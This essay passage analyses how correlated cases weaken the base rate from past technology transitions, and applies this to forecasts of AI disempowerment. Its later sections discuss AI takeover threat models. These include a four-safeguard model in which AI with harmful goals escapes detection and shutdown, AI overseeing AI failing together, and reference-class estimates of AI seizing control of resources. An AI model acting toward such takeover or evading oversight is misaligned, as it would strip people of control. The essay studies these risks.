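Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. They first used a placebo test, which replaces the historical variable with one that cannot have affected the outcome. Researchers often make a placebo by shuffling the real values among the cases, but this doesn't work for places because it destroys the resemblance between neighbours that the test is meant to allow for. Shuffling could, for example, give Brazil the income of Switzerland and neighbouring Argentina that of Rwanda.

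Instead, they removed broad geographical trends from the historical variable and measured how quickly the remaining similarity faded with distance. They generated many artificial variables, or placebos, with the same pattern and reran the study's regression with each one. If a study's method handles dependence properly, about 5 per cent of the placebos should look significant at the 5 per cent level. They could build placebos for 24 of the studies, and in 21 of those, more than 10 per cent of the placebos looked significant.

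Large-scale trends, such as the income gap between northern and southern Italy, caused part of the problem. Simple controls for region or for latitude and longitude made ten of the 30 results insignificant. Conley and Kelly therefore added more flexible controls for geography, then divided each study's places into a few large groups, usually four.

Large groups help because most of their towns are far from any border with another group. Towns on either side of a border still resemble each other, so if groups are small and many towns are near a border, the averages of neighbouring groups are correlated. The averages of large groups are nearly independent. Conley, Kelly and Kozbur (2025) give the theory behind this in *Improved Spatial Dependence-Robust Inference via Pre-whitening*, which requires that dependence fades with distance. But four groups provide little information about how much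 group averages vary, so a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Most of the original studies had reported p-values of 0.001 or lower. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if the variables were unrelated. After the corrections, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 per cent level and two more at 10 per cent. The two results significant at 5 per cent relate Spanish incomes to the Inquisition, and trust to folktales in which tricksters are punished. In the study closest to the history of technology, which relates countries' incomes today to their level of technology in 1000 BC, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.23.

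Conley and Kelly insist that they have not disproved any of these studies. They tested one regression from each, and others in the same study might hold up better. A test based on four groups can also easily miss a real effect. They write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether the past matters as much as persistence researchers believe or as little as most historians suspect.

Becker and Voth, who each co-wrote at least one of the 30 re-examined studies, now work on the same problem. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software that detects and corrects for an extreme form of spatial dependence.

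### Comparisons between countries

Psychologists and economists also compare whole countries, which can resemble one another without being neighbours. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs inherited from a common Polynesian population. The researchers measured how much of the variation between countries was linked to location and to shared ancestry, using the relatedness of languages as a guide to ancestry. For measures of economic development and cultural values, it was often more than half.

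They then reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of these subjects, 50 on each, to see how many had tried to control for dependence.

| Subject | Articles with at least one control for dependence | Individual analyses with a control |
|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 42% | 5% |
| Cultural values | 8% | 1% |

Newer articles did no better than older ones, and articles in the most prestigious journals did, if anything, slightly worse.

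Many of the usual controls were also too weak. Claessens and colleagues simulated 236 countries with two unrelated variables that both depended strongly on location. Without any control, 77 per cent of the simulations gave a false positive. Controlling for latitude left the rate above 50 per cent. Controlling for continent left it at 35 per cent, because even within a continent, nearby countries are more alike than distant ones. A model in which similarity declines with distance reduced the rate to 23 per cent and could still detect real relationships.

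Finally, Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations with models of this kind. Six of the 12 were compatible with no relationship, including four of the six that concerned economic development. This result is milder than Conley and Kelly's, but the two teams used different methods on different studies, so the difference is weak evidence about which field is more reliable. Claessens and colleagues mostly tested the simplest version of each finding, and they accept that they cannot reject the original claims.

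*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), an article in the journal *Cross-Cultural Research*, argues against their call for routine controls. Controlling for dependence, it argues, can remove a bias, improve precision, make no difference, reduce precision or introduce a new bias. Suppose a crop makes countries richer but grows in only one part of the world. Controlling for region would remove nearly all the variation in the crop and leave almost nothing from which to estimate its effect. The article recommends that researchers first work out what caused the dependence.

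In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, Claessens's side defended its simulations and argued that the usual controls perform badly whether or not anyone has a better model. But the two sides agree that the right control depends on how the resemblance between cases arose. For technology transitions, this favours grouping cases by shared institutions or inventions, where these are known, over grouping them by century for convenience.

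### From correlations to a base rate

These studies estimate correlations between two variables, while a base rate is a single proportion. The share of their results that stayed significant after the corrections therefore doesn't show how much to discount the record of past technologies. Only two of the 30 persistence results were still significant at the 5 per cent level, but that does not mean a clean record has lost nearly all its value as evidence.

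False correlations of this kind arise when two variables both cluster and their patterns happen to match. In the simulations by Claessens and colleagues, false positives rose above the expected rate only when both variables depended at least moderately on location or ancestry. A base rate involves only one variable, so it has no second pattern to match.

In another respect, a base rate is more vulnerable than a correlation. *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference* (2021) explains that the variance of a simple average depends on the correlations between all the observations. Clustering in one variable is therefore enough to inflate it. Among Conley and Kelly's 250 imaginary towns, dependence increased the variance of the slope about fivefold and that of the average about twentyfold, judging by how often large t-statistics occurred. The towns were therefore equivalent to about 50 independent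 ones for estimating a correlation, but only about 12 for estimating an average. A failure rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the larger increase in variance would apply to it if transitions were as dependent as these towns.

Nobody knows how strongly the outcomes of technology transitions are correlated. The towns' correlations describe things like income and literacy across space, while most technology transitions are linked by time and institutions. The studies show that strong dependence is common in data about human societies, which makes it hard to defend an assumption of zero correlation, but they don't show what value a forecaster should use instead.

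### A sample chosen for independence

One way to reduce dependence is to choose cases that have little to do with each other. Anthropologists tried this with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. George Murdock had compiled information on about 1,200 peoples and sorted them into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures. He and Douglas White then selected one well-documented culture from each group. Their sample, published in 1969, contains 186 societies, including the Mbuti of central Africa, the ancient Romans and the modern Russians.

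Eff (2001), in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*, tested whether the selection had worked. The sample still included 13 societies that spoke Bantoid languages, a family found in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Eff checked 1,700 variables recorded for the 186 societies to see whether societies resembled each other more if they were close together or spoke related languages. Chance alone would have produced a positive result for about 10 per cent of the variables, but Eff found one for 44 per cent when testing by distance and 43 per cent when testing by language.

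The figures varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Variables tested | Related to distance | Related to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence economy | 22 | 91% | 95% |
| Political organization | 18 | 67% | 72% |
| Political decision-making and conflict | 42 | 48% | 45% |
| Kin avoidance | 29 | 7% | 10% |

Kin avoidance includes customs like the avoidance rule that Tylor counted. Those customs cluster no more than chance would predict here, so Galton's objection would have had much less force against a study of this sample. Dependence remained strong for political organization, the closest of these subjects to the question of who controls a society's institutions. The same cases can therefore be nearly independent for one outcome and far from independent for another.

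Selection also discards data. Murdock and White dropped about a thousand peoples and still had 186, although Claessens and colleagues note that the smaller number makes real relationships harder to detect. A forecaster who starts with Lipsey's 25 technologies can drop far fewer before the sample becomes too small.

### Adding countries and lesser technologies

An optimist could instead lengthen the list by adding technologies that just missed Lipsey's criteria, or by counting each country's experience of the railway separately. How much this helps depends on where the new cases come from. If every pair of cases in a group has correlation ρ, the group's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many cases it contains. If ρ is 0.5 within each era, each era counts as at most two independent cases.

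The table below extends the earlier example of five eras with five transitions each, keeping ρ at 0.5 and assuming every added case was also a success. The upper bounds come from the beta-binomial model, and the last column shows what a forecaster would get by treating all cases as independent.

| Record | Cases | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound | Bound if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
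| Five eras of five | 25 | 8.3 | 24% | 11% |
| Five eras of ten | 50 | 9.1 | 19% | 6% |
| Five eras of twenty | 100 | 9.5 | 16% | 3% |
| Six eras of five | 30 | 10.0 | 20% | 10% |
| Ten eras of five | 50 | 16.7 | 13% | 6% |

Adding five cases from a new, separate era lowers the bound almost as much as adding 25 from the existing eras. Adding 25 cases from new eras lowers it more than adding 75 from the existing eras.

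Most of the proposed additions to Lipsey's list belong to groups of related technologies already on it. The additions that Ruttan and Cave and colleagues propose include vaccines, the penny post, nuclear power and computer-controlled machine tools, which all came into use after 1750, the period when the list is already most crowded. Nuclear power could have led to a disaster, but the penny post, like the laser, is an easy case, with little chance of one. The table gives too much weight to easy cases because it assumes that each added technology was as likely to fail as the rest.

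Adding countries to a sample is more promising, but adding regions within a country is not. *Matters Arising* (2025), a comment on an economic analysis of climate change, found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country in the variation that the analysis's model left unexplained. At that level, a hundred regions would provide only about as much information as one and a half independent ones.

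Separate countries are usually less alike, although distance is a poor guide to similarity. Claessens notes in a tutorial on these methods that Britain and New Zealand are culturally similar despite being on opposite sides of the world. New Zealand's railways would therefore add less independent evidence to Britain's record than the distance suggests.

Japan would probably add more information. It opened its first railway in 1872 with British engineers and equipment, so it was not an independent case of the technology. But its government had developed separately from Britain's, and its leaders could have handled industrialization very differently. For a forecast about control, whether countries made their political decisions separately matters more than where their locomotives came from. A country adds information to the extent that its outcome could have differed while the outcomes already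 on the list stayed the same.

Extra cases can also make a forecast worse if the forecaster ignores their dependence. Conley, Kelly and Kozbur cite a result by the economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson that, in data with extreme spatial dependence, the ordinary t-statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, so more data makes a false finding look more certain. Similarly, a forecaster who expanded the record in the table to 100 technologies from the same five eras and treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 3 per cent, while the model that allows for dependence gives 16 per cent.

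## Whether shared institutions weaken or strengthen the forecast

So far, dependence between cases has weakened the optimist's forecast, because it leaves the record with fewer independent cases. But it can also strengthen the forecast. If AI is arriving under the same institutions that handled the computer and the Internet, whatever made those transitions go well may protect people again. In that case, their outcomes are better evidence about AI than the same number of unrelated successes would be.

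### Known groups and new ones

The value of a grouped record depends on whether the next case comes from a group already in the data or from a new group. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two prediction tasks in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*.

A tutorial for the statistical software Stan uses the batting records of 18 professional baseball players from 1970. In their first 45 attempts each, the players got a hit about 27 per cent of the time on average. Roberto Clemente managed 40 per cent in those attempts and 35 per cent over the rest of the season, while Max Alvis managed 16 per cent and then 20. Both men moved towards the average, but their early records were still useful guides to their later ones. For a player who is not in the data, a forecaster has only the average. In the history of technology, a set of institutions corresponds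 to a player and each transition to an attempt.

Analysts often test forecasts by hiding one observation and predicting it from the rest. With school grades, this means predicting a student's grade while classmates' grades are still in the data, which *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes as closer to interpolation than to prediction. Similarly, it is easy to predict that society coped with the Internet if the computer is still on the list. Hiding a whole era is a harder test, but the example of five eras with five transitions each allows only five such tests.

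### How five successes change the next forecast

In the beta-binomial model, each success in a group is evidence that the group is safe. Suppose the forecaster knows that the average failure rate across groups is 10 per cent, and ρ is 0.5. After five successes in a group, its next case fails with probability 0.1/6, or 1.7 per cent, while the first case in a new group still fails with probability 10 per cent. If ρ is 0.1, the two probabilities are 6.4 and 10 per cent.

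For a group with m successes and no failures, and an average failure rate of p, the probability that the next case fails is

p × (1 − ρ) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the design effect for a group of m cases, so the design effect reduces both the effective sample size and the forecast for the group's next case.

Treating everything since 1750 as one group raised the upper bound on the failure rate. But if AI belongs to that group, the group's 12 completed transitions lower the forecast to 0.8 per cent, with the same p and ρ.

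The forecast depends heavily on how the cases are related. If a single event decides all the outcomes in half of the groups, and the rest are independent, five successes lower the next case's probability of failure to 4 per cent. If some groups are perfectly safe and the others share one high failure rate, the probability falls to 0.2 per cent. If each case depends on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, it falls to 5 per cent. All three figures are below 10 per cent, but the highest is about 25 times the lowest.

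### What the same record implies for a new group

Dependence has the opposite effect on the forecast for a new group. It makes a record with no failures more likely at any given average failure rate, so such a record is weaker evidence that the rate is low. If the average rate is 10 per cent, five groups of five cases would all be free of failures 31 per cent of the time when ρ is 0.5, against 7 per cent when the cases are independent. A large enough failure would also leave no one to record it, so any surviving record is biased towards success.

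In practice, nobody knows the average rate. The following table is based on treating every average from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible at first, then updating on the 25 successes.

| ρ | Next case in one of the five groups | First case in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 13% |

The starting assumption is arbitrary, so the differences between the columns matter more than the exact figures. At ρ = 0.5, the forecast for a new group is six times the forecast for a known one.

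A forecaster who is unsure where AI belongs can average the two columns, weighting them by the probability of each answer. With even odds and ρ at 0.5, the average is about 4.6 per cent, higher than the 3.7 per cent for independent cases. Dependence lowers the figure only if the forecaster is at least 63 per cent confident that AI belongs to one of the existing groups. At ρ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 73 per cent. An optimist who appeals to shared institutions therefore has to argue that AI belongs to the group those institutions created, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

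### The argument that modern institutions adapt better

A reader who commented on Manheim's essay suggested a comparison with natural resources. Oil and diamonds have ruined societies with weak institutions, but countries with strong institutions can use them well. On this view, today's democracies are like Norway when it found oil, and will avoid many of the mistakes people made centuries ago. The reader did not fully believe the argument and remained pessimistic. Another reader added that modern societies are more used to technological change and have industries devoted to anticipating it.

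Considerable historical evidence supports this argument. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors only in 1833, decades after the first cotton mills, and most British adults could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. A worker displaced today in a rich democracy usually has a vote, some unemployment insurance and a regulator to complain to. Manheim agreed that regulation had stopped the worst abuses of the Industrial Revolution.

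Research on natural resources also suggests that existing institutions affect what happens after a shock. *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) measures windfalls by changes in the price of each country's main export. It compares each country with itself over time, using a scale from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. In Kazakhstan, for example, the price of oil doubled in the three years before 2002, when new restrictions on political parties helped lower the country's score from −4 to −6.

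In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik found a similar pattern in economic growth. They divided 42 countries, all with resource exports above 10 per cent of GDP, into halves by the quality of their institutions. In the half with worse institutions, countries that depended more on resources tended to grow more slowly between 1965 and 1990. In the other half, the relationship was weak and statistically insignificant.

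Both studies give an optimist some reason to group cases by institutions rather than by technology. But if modern institutions are much better than those of 1800, the steam engine and the factory system belong to a different group. Lipsey's list has perhaps four technologies that came into common use under fully modern institutions: the computer, the Internet, lean production and biotechnology. With ρ at 0.5 and an average failure rate of 10 per cent, four successes lower the forecast chance of failure to 2 per cent. That is still encouraging, but the optimist can no longer count all 12 successes since 1750 as evidence about one set of institutions.

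### How well Norway supports the argument

Manheim replied that Norway escaped the resource curse because oil was a far smaller part of its economy than in the countries that suffered most. He doubted that natural resources had ever been good for a country where they made up most of GDP, though he accepted that institutions matter.

Oil and gas still provide more than a fifth of Norway's GDP, according to The Star's *Norway grapples with economy’s dependence on oil and gas* (2026). That is not a small share, though it is far from a majority. Botswana is a harder case for Manheim. Mehlum and colleagues report that diamonds provided 40 per cent of its GDP, yet its economy had grown faster than any other since 1965. Other economists attribute this growth to good institutions.

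Their economic model allows for both explanations. Entrepreneurs can either produce goods or try to grab income from resources. Institutions determine the ratio of what producers receive of that income to what grabbers receive, which is 0 if grabbers take everything and 1 if grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone chooses production only if the ratio is at least R/(R + P), where R is income from resources and P is the profit from production when everyone produces. The ratio must be at least 0.2 if R is a quarter of P, and at least 0.8 if R is four times P. Institutions that keep everyone producing after a modest windfall may therefore not do so after a much larger one.

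The model is about growth, but the same reasoning could apply to political control. If AI came to produce most of a country's income, its institutions would have to withstand far greater temptation than Norway's ever did.

Norway also continued to depend on its citizens for revenue, partly by choice. According to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, taxes and social contributions from outside the petroleum sector came to just over 40 per cent of mainland GDP in 2025. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) explains that oil companies pay a marginal tax rate of 78 per cent and that the government's petroleum income goes into a national fund. A fiscal rule lets the government spend some of this money without drawing down the fund's capital, so politicians can't simply replace ordinary taxes with each year's oil income.

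An optimist can reasonably take this as evidence that a democracy can choose to keep depending on its citizens. Norway could do so because it had a large non-oil economy to tax. If AI replaced most human labour, a democracy might have no comparable income to tax.

Norway is a single case, and institutions were not the only thing in its favour. In their blog article *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik also credit the technical difficulty of extracting oil at sea, which stimulated productive work. A commenter on Drago and Laine's essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, objected to the common comparison of Norway with Congo, arguing that the countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that institutions alone made the difference.

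### How AI could leave the group

The case against including AI is that it may end institutions' need for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues regard that need as the reason institutions served people. If it disappeared, a parliament could keep its rules and elections, but its past successes would be weaker evidence about how it would behave.

Oil is a partial precedent for such a change. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, re-examined several prominent studies that had dropped every observation with a missing value. On average, this excluded more than 40 per cent of the eligible observations and left democracies overrepresented, because dictatorships publish less data. Lall replaced each missing value with several statistically plausible ones and repeated the analyses. Oil and similar revenue appeared to prolong dictatorships and destabilise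 democracies, but only after about 1980.

Lall's explanation is that many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect most of the profits themselves. Lall's analysis supports the conclusion of Andersen and Ross, who criticised an influential earlier study for assuming that the relationship between oil and democracy had stayed the same for 200 years. A forecaster who relied on the older record would have missed the change, even though the commodity and many of the countries were the same.

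The finding about democracies is disputed. Caselli and Tesei found no effect on them, and Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that existing theories do not necessarily predict one. Their study of 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 found that dependence on resources makes autocracies less likely to become democratic. Caselli and Tesei looked at changes in export prices, while Lall looked at whether regimes survived when they had more oil revenue. Lall's question is more relevant to AI, which would probably change government revenue permanently, but a single disputed result is weak evidence.

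Welfare states are also less secure than a comparison with 1800 suggests, because they depend heavily on taxes on work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent but shifts income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Automating more public services saves money, but if the provision of services responds to demand, it still increases pressure on public budgets in all but two countries. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem.

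Governments could respond by taxing AI. *Position* (2026) argues that they should do so before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that lost this incentive through oil, though it overstates its case when it claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. But the tax would protect people only if they could still force governments to spend the revenue on them.

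AI could also belong to the existing group at first and leave it later. It resembles the computer as long as firms and governments still need most people to work. If that need disappears, a decade of successful regulation would be weak evidence of how well regulation will work in the next decade.

### What present institutions could reveal

Tax and budget data would be some of the most useful evidence. If governments set up funds and spending rules for AI income, as Norway did for oil, while they still rely on taxes on wages, that would favour including AI in the modern group. The evidence would be stronger if the rules survived a recession or a change of government. If governments came to depend on payments from a few AI companies without such limits, the comparison with Norway would no longer support the optimist.

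Researchers could also study how democracies treat people whose work nobody needs. They could compare long-term unemployed citizens, who can vote, with long-term unemployed immigrants, many of whom cannot. Tracking both groups' benefits and legal protections over time, in countries with similar budgets, would help separate the effect of having a vote from the effect of being useful to an employer. If governments continue to protect people who have votes but little economic value, AI is more likely to be another case for the same institutions. If protection declines as a group becomes less useful, even though its members can vote, AI looks more like the first case of a new kind.

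Regulation is a third area to watch. Jedlička notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and a government able to halt a profitable system could interrupt it. The most informative cases would be those where a regulator acted against a company the government relied on for revenue or defence, and the courts upheld the decision. Fines on ordinary software companies are much less informative, because earlier governments could impose them too.

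In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine themselves reject the view that disempowerment is inevitable and propose strengthening democratic institutions while people still have economic power. If governments follow that advice, they will also make the optimist's choice of group more accurate.

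## How far arguments about AI itself should move the base rate

Whichever group AI belongs to, past transitions give only a starting estimate. A forecaster must then decide how far to adjust it for arguments about AI itself, such as the claim that AI will end institutions' need for people. Bayes' rule gives the exact adjustment, but applying it requires a likelihood ratio, which nobody knows how to measure for such arguments.

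### Updating in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1:4. Bayes' rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

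The commuter's train was late on 6 of 60 days, so the odds of a late train are 6:54, or 1:9. Snow fell on four of the six late days and one of the 54 punctual ones, so it was 36 times as common on late days. Multiplying 1:9 by 36 gives 4:1, or 80 per cent, the same figure the commuter got by counting only the snowy days.

After n independent cases with no failures, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1:(n + 1) that the next case fails. The 25 transitions in the running example give prior odds of 1:26 if they are independent. If ρ is 0.5 within eras, the effective sample size is 8.3 and the odds are 1:9.3. If each era counts as a single case, the odds are 1:6. The following table shows how two arguments, with likelihood ratios of 5 and 20, would change each of these prior odds.

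| Effective sample size | Prior odds of failure | Before any argument | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1:26 | 3.7% | 16% | 43% |
| 8.3 | 1:9.3 | 9.7% | 35% | 68% |
| 5 | 1:6 | 14% | 45% | 77% |

If the base rate rests on 25 independent cases, an argument must have a likelihood ratio of 26 to make failure as likely as not. If it rests on only five, a ratio of 6 is enough. Manheim remarks that views about what is changing could overwhelm the base rate, which is easy to accept with five cases but would take a much stronger argument with 25.

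Reassuring arguments work the same way, with ratios below 1. An argument with a ratio of 1/5 would lower the five-case estimate from 14 to 3 per cent, slightly below the estimate from 25 independent successes alone. An optimist whose 25 cases count as only five because they are not independent can therefore offset the difference with one argument about AI of that strength.

A forecaster can easily count the same argument twice. With ρ at 0.5, the full model gave a 1.3 per cent chance of failure if AI belongs to a known group, and 7.8 per cent if it is the first case of a new one. The claim that AI ends institutions' need for people is a reason to use the higher figure. Switching to that figure because of the claim already multiplies the odds by about six, so the forecaster should not multiply them again by 5 or 20 for the same claim.

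### Why nobody can measure the ratio for an argument

The commuter could calculate the ratio for snow because the 60 days included both late and punctual trains. To do the same for an argument, a forecaster would need to know how often equally persuasive arguments preceded failed transitions and how often they preceded successful ones. A clean record has no failures, so the forecaster cannot estimate the first number from it.

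The historical record provides some evidence about the rate of false alarms. If equally persuasive warnings preceded half of the successful transitions, the likelihood ratio cannot be more than 2, even if every failure had such a warning. A ratio of 20 requires a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or less, so at most about one of Lipsey's 25 technologies could have attracted an equally persuasive warning.

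Even a record with no false alarms would not establish a ratio that high. Twenty-five independent cases with no false alarms would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 11 per cent, by the same calculation that gave the upper bound on failures. The largest ratio they could establish is about 9, though the true ratio could be higher. With ρ at 0.5, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises to 24 per cent and the largest ratio they could establish falls to about 4.

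Some past warnings were false alarms. The American commission of 1964, for example, expected mass automation, but it was worried about jobs rather than loss of control. A list of past warnings about loss of control would be more relevant, but someone would have to judge how persuasive each warning was at the time, knowing that it turned out to be wrong.

An argument for leaving AI out of the reference class changes the odds of failure by a factor that depends on the base rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such an argument is correct, and a 50 per cent chance of failure if it is. The overall probability of failure is then 0.2 × 0.5 plus 0.8 times the base rate. This comes to 13 per cent with 25 independent cases and 21 per cent with five, so the argument multiplies the odds of failure by 3.9 and 1.6 respectively. It also makes the sample size matter less,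 because going from 25 cases to five changes the odds less than twofold once the argument is included.

People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about how far the arguments should move the base rate. AgentMa complained that well-informed people put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. If they all started from the same base rate, the likelihood ratios they assign to the arguments differ by up to a factor of 99.

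### Arguments that share a premise

When several arguments support the same conclusion, their ratios can be multiplied together only if the arguments are independent once we know the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. If each argument had a ratio of 5, multiplying them would give 125, and the estimate from 25 independent cases would rise to 83 per cent. But the arguments are not independent, because all three depend on the assumption that AI will do most human work better and more cheaply. If that assumption is wrong, all three are much weaker.

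The problem is the same as with Galton's tribes, and a simple model gives a similar correction. Suppose each argument is a noisy signal of the outcome, where the noise is normally distributed and has correlation ρ between any two arguments. Three arguments with a likelihood ratio of 5 each then have a combined ratio of 5 to the power of 3/(1 + 2ρ). The denominator is the design effect for a group of three.

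| ρ between arguments | Combined ratio | Probability of failure, 25 cases | Probability of failure, 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 83% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 30% | 65% |
| 1 | 5 | 16% | 45% |

A shared premise also limits how far arguments can raise the probability of failure. If a forecaster gives the premise a 60 per cent chance, and failure has only its base rate of 3.7 per cent when the premise is false, arguments that rely on the premise cannot raise that probability above about 61 per cent, however many there are. Optimistic arguments can also share a premise. The proposals to audit AI systems, limit their access and fine careless companies all assume that governments will still be willing and able to enforce such rules.

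Dependence between safeguards, on the other hand, makes failure more likely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
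- people detect and disable the dangerous ones.

If each of four safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25 per cent.

Grossi objects that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. If half of the oversight methods need AI systems with safe goals, those methods are useless once the third safeguard has failed. The last safeguard then has a 75 per cent chance of failing, and the total risk rises to 9.4 per cent. If some of the remaining methods depend on a ban, the total rises to 10.4 per cent. Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, a frightening accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research, someone builds a powerful system anyway, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

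These calculations treat ignorance as a 50 per cent probability, which Grossi admits is controversial. The results also depend heavily on how many safeguards are counted. Adding one unknown safeguard with a 50 per cent chance of working halves the original 6.25 per cent, and adding four reduces it to 0.4 per cent. Since nobody knows how many unknown safeguards there are, Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

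### Estimates from rival reference classes

Going from 25 effective cases to five changes the odds of failure about fourfold, but choosing a different reference class can change them far more. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares several reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. It estimates two outcomes, human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control.

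Freitas-Groff collected many past frequencies for each class and averaged them, weighting each by judgement. The table below gives the results for extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
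| Serious defects in consumer products | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other known threats of extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,200. The bottom row covers threats such as asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics and nuclear war. Freitas-Groff thinks its average is probably too low for AGI, because a system that pursues goals could be better at killing everyone than an accident.

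The figures for species depend on how broadly one defines the reference class. About half of all species of large animals went extinct soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff knew of no great ape besides humans that had caused an extinction, so he divided that half by the eight species of great ape to get 6 per cent. Dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. The 6.7 per cent in the table is an ordinary weighted average, while a geometric one, which gives less influence to a few very high estimates, is 0.5 per cent.

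The class of past inventions is closest to the record of technology transitions. It also contains no failures, since no invention has wiped out humanity. For a record of n cases with no failures, Freitas-Groff estimated the failure rate as 1/(2n + 2), using the common alternative to Laplace's rule.

Freitas-Groff counts the threatening inventions in three ways, and we can infer each count from its rate. Counting inventions separately gives about 81 and a rate of 0.6 per cent. Grouping them into distinct categories gives about nine and a rate of 5 per cent. Estimating how many would have seemed threatening, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that do, gives about seven and a rate of 6.3 per cent. The odds rise about elevenfold from the largest count to the smallest. Freitas-Groff reduced 81 inventions to nine because some had made others obsolete, which is one of the ways technologies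 on Lipsey's list also depend on each other.

Across all the reference classes, Freitas-Groff puts the starting probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise these to 0.2 and 80 per cent. A forecaster's choice of class can therefore decide whether a strong argument has any practical effect.

The classes' averages differ less for control of resources. They range from 6 per cent for species to 31 per cent for the share of the economy that AI might run within 50 years, about a sevenfold difference in odds. Control of resources looks closer to gradual disempowerment, but it is not the same thing. Companies own more than half of the world's assets in Freitas-Groff's data, yet people own and run those companies. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between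 the average estimates for extinction (0.03 to 4 per cent) and for control of resources (16 to 26 per cent).

Critics call this exercise reference-class tennis because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. People who think AI is very dangerous generally have to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. If they do, they should not also count the second-species argument as new evidence.

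Freitas-Groff intends the figures as a starting point and recommends updating them by the odds ratio that each argument implies. This is the procedure described above, and it is missing the same number.

### How well people have forecast AI

The premise that AI will keep improving quickly is easier to test, because people have made dated forecasts about it. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI outcomes.

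| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

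On average, superforecasters gave what happened a 9.7 per cent probability, and domain experts gave it 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

We can measure the likelihood ratio here. If we treat the two sets of forecasts as rival theories of AI progress, each outcome favours the experts' theory by the ratio in the last column. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. They are far from independent, because the same advances in language models led to all four. If they counted as a single surprise, the ratio would be only between 2 and 4.

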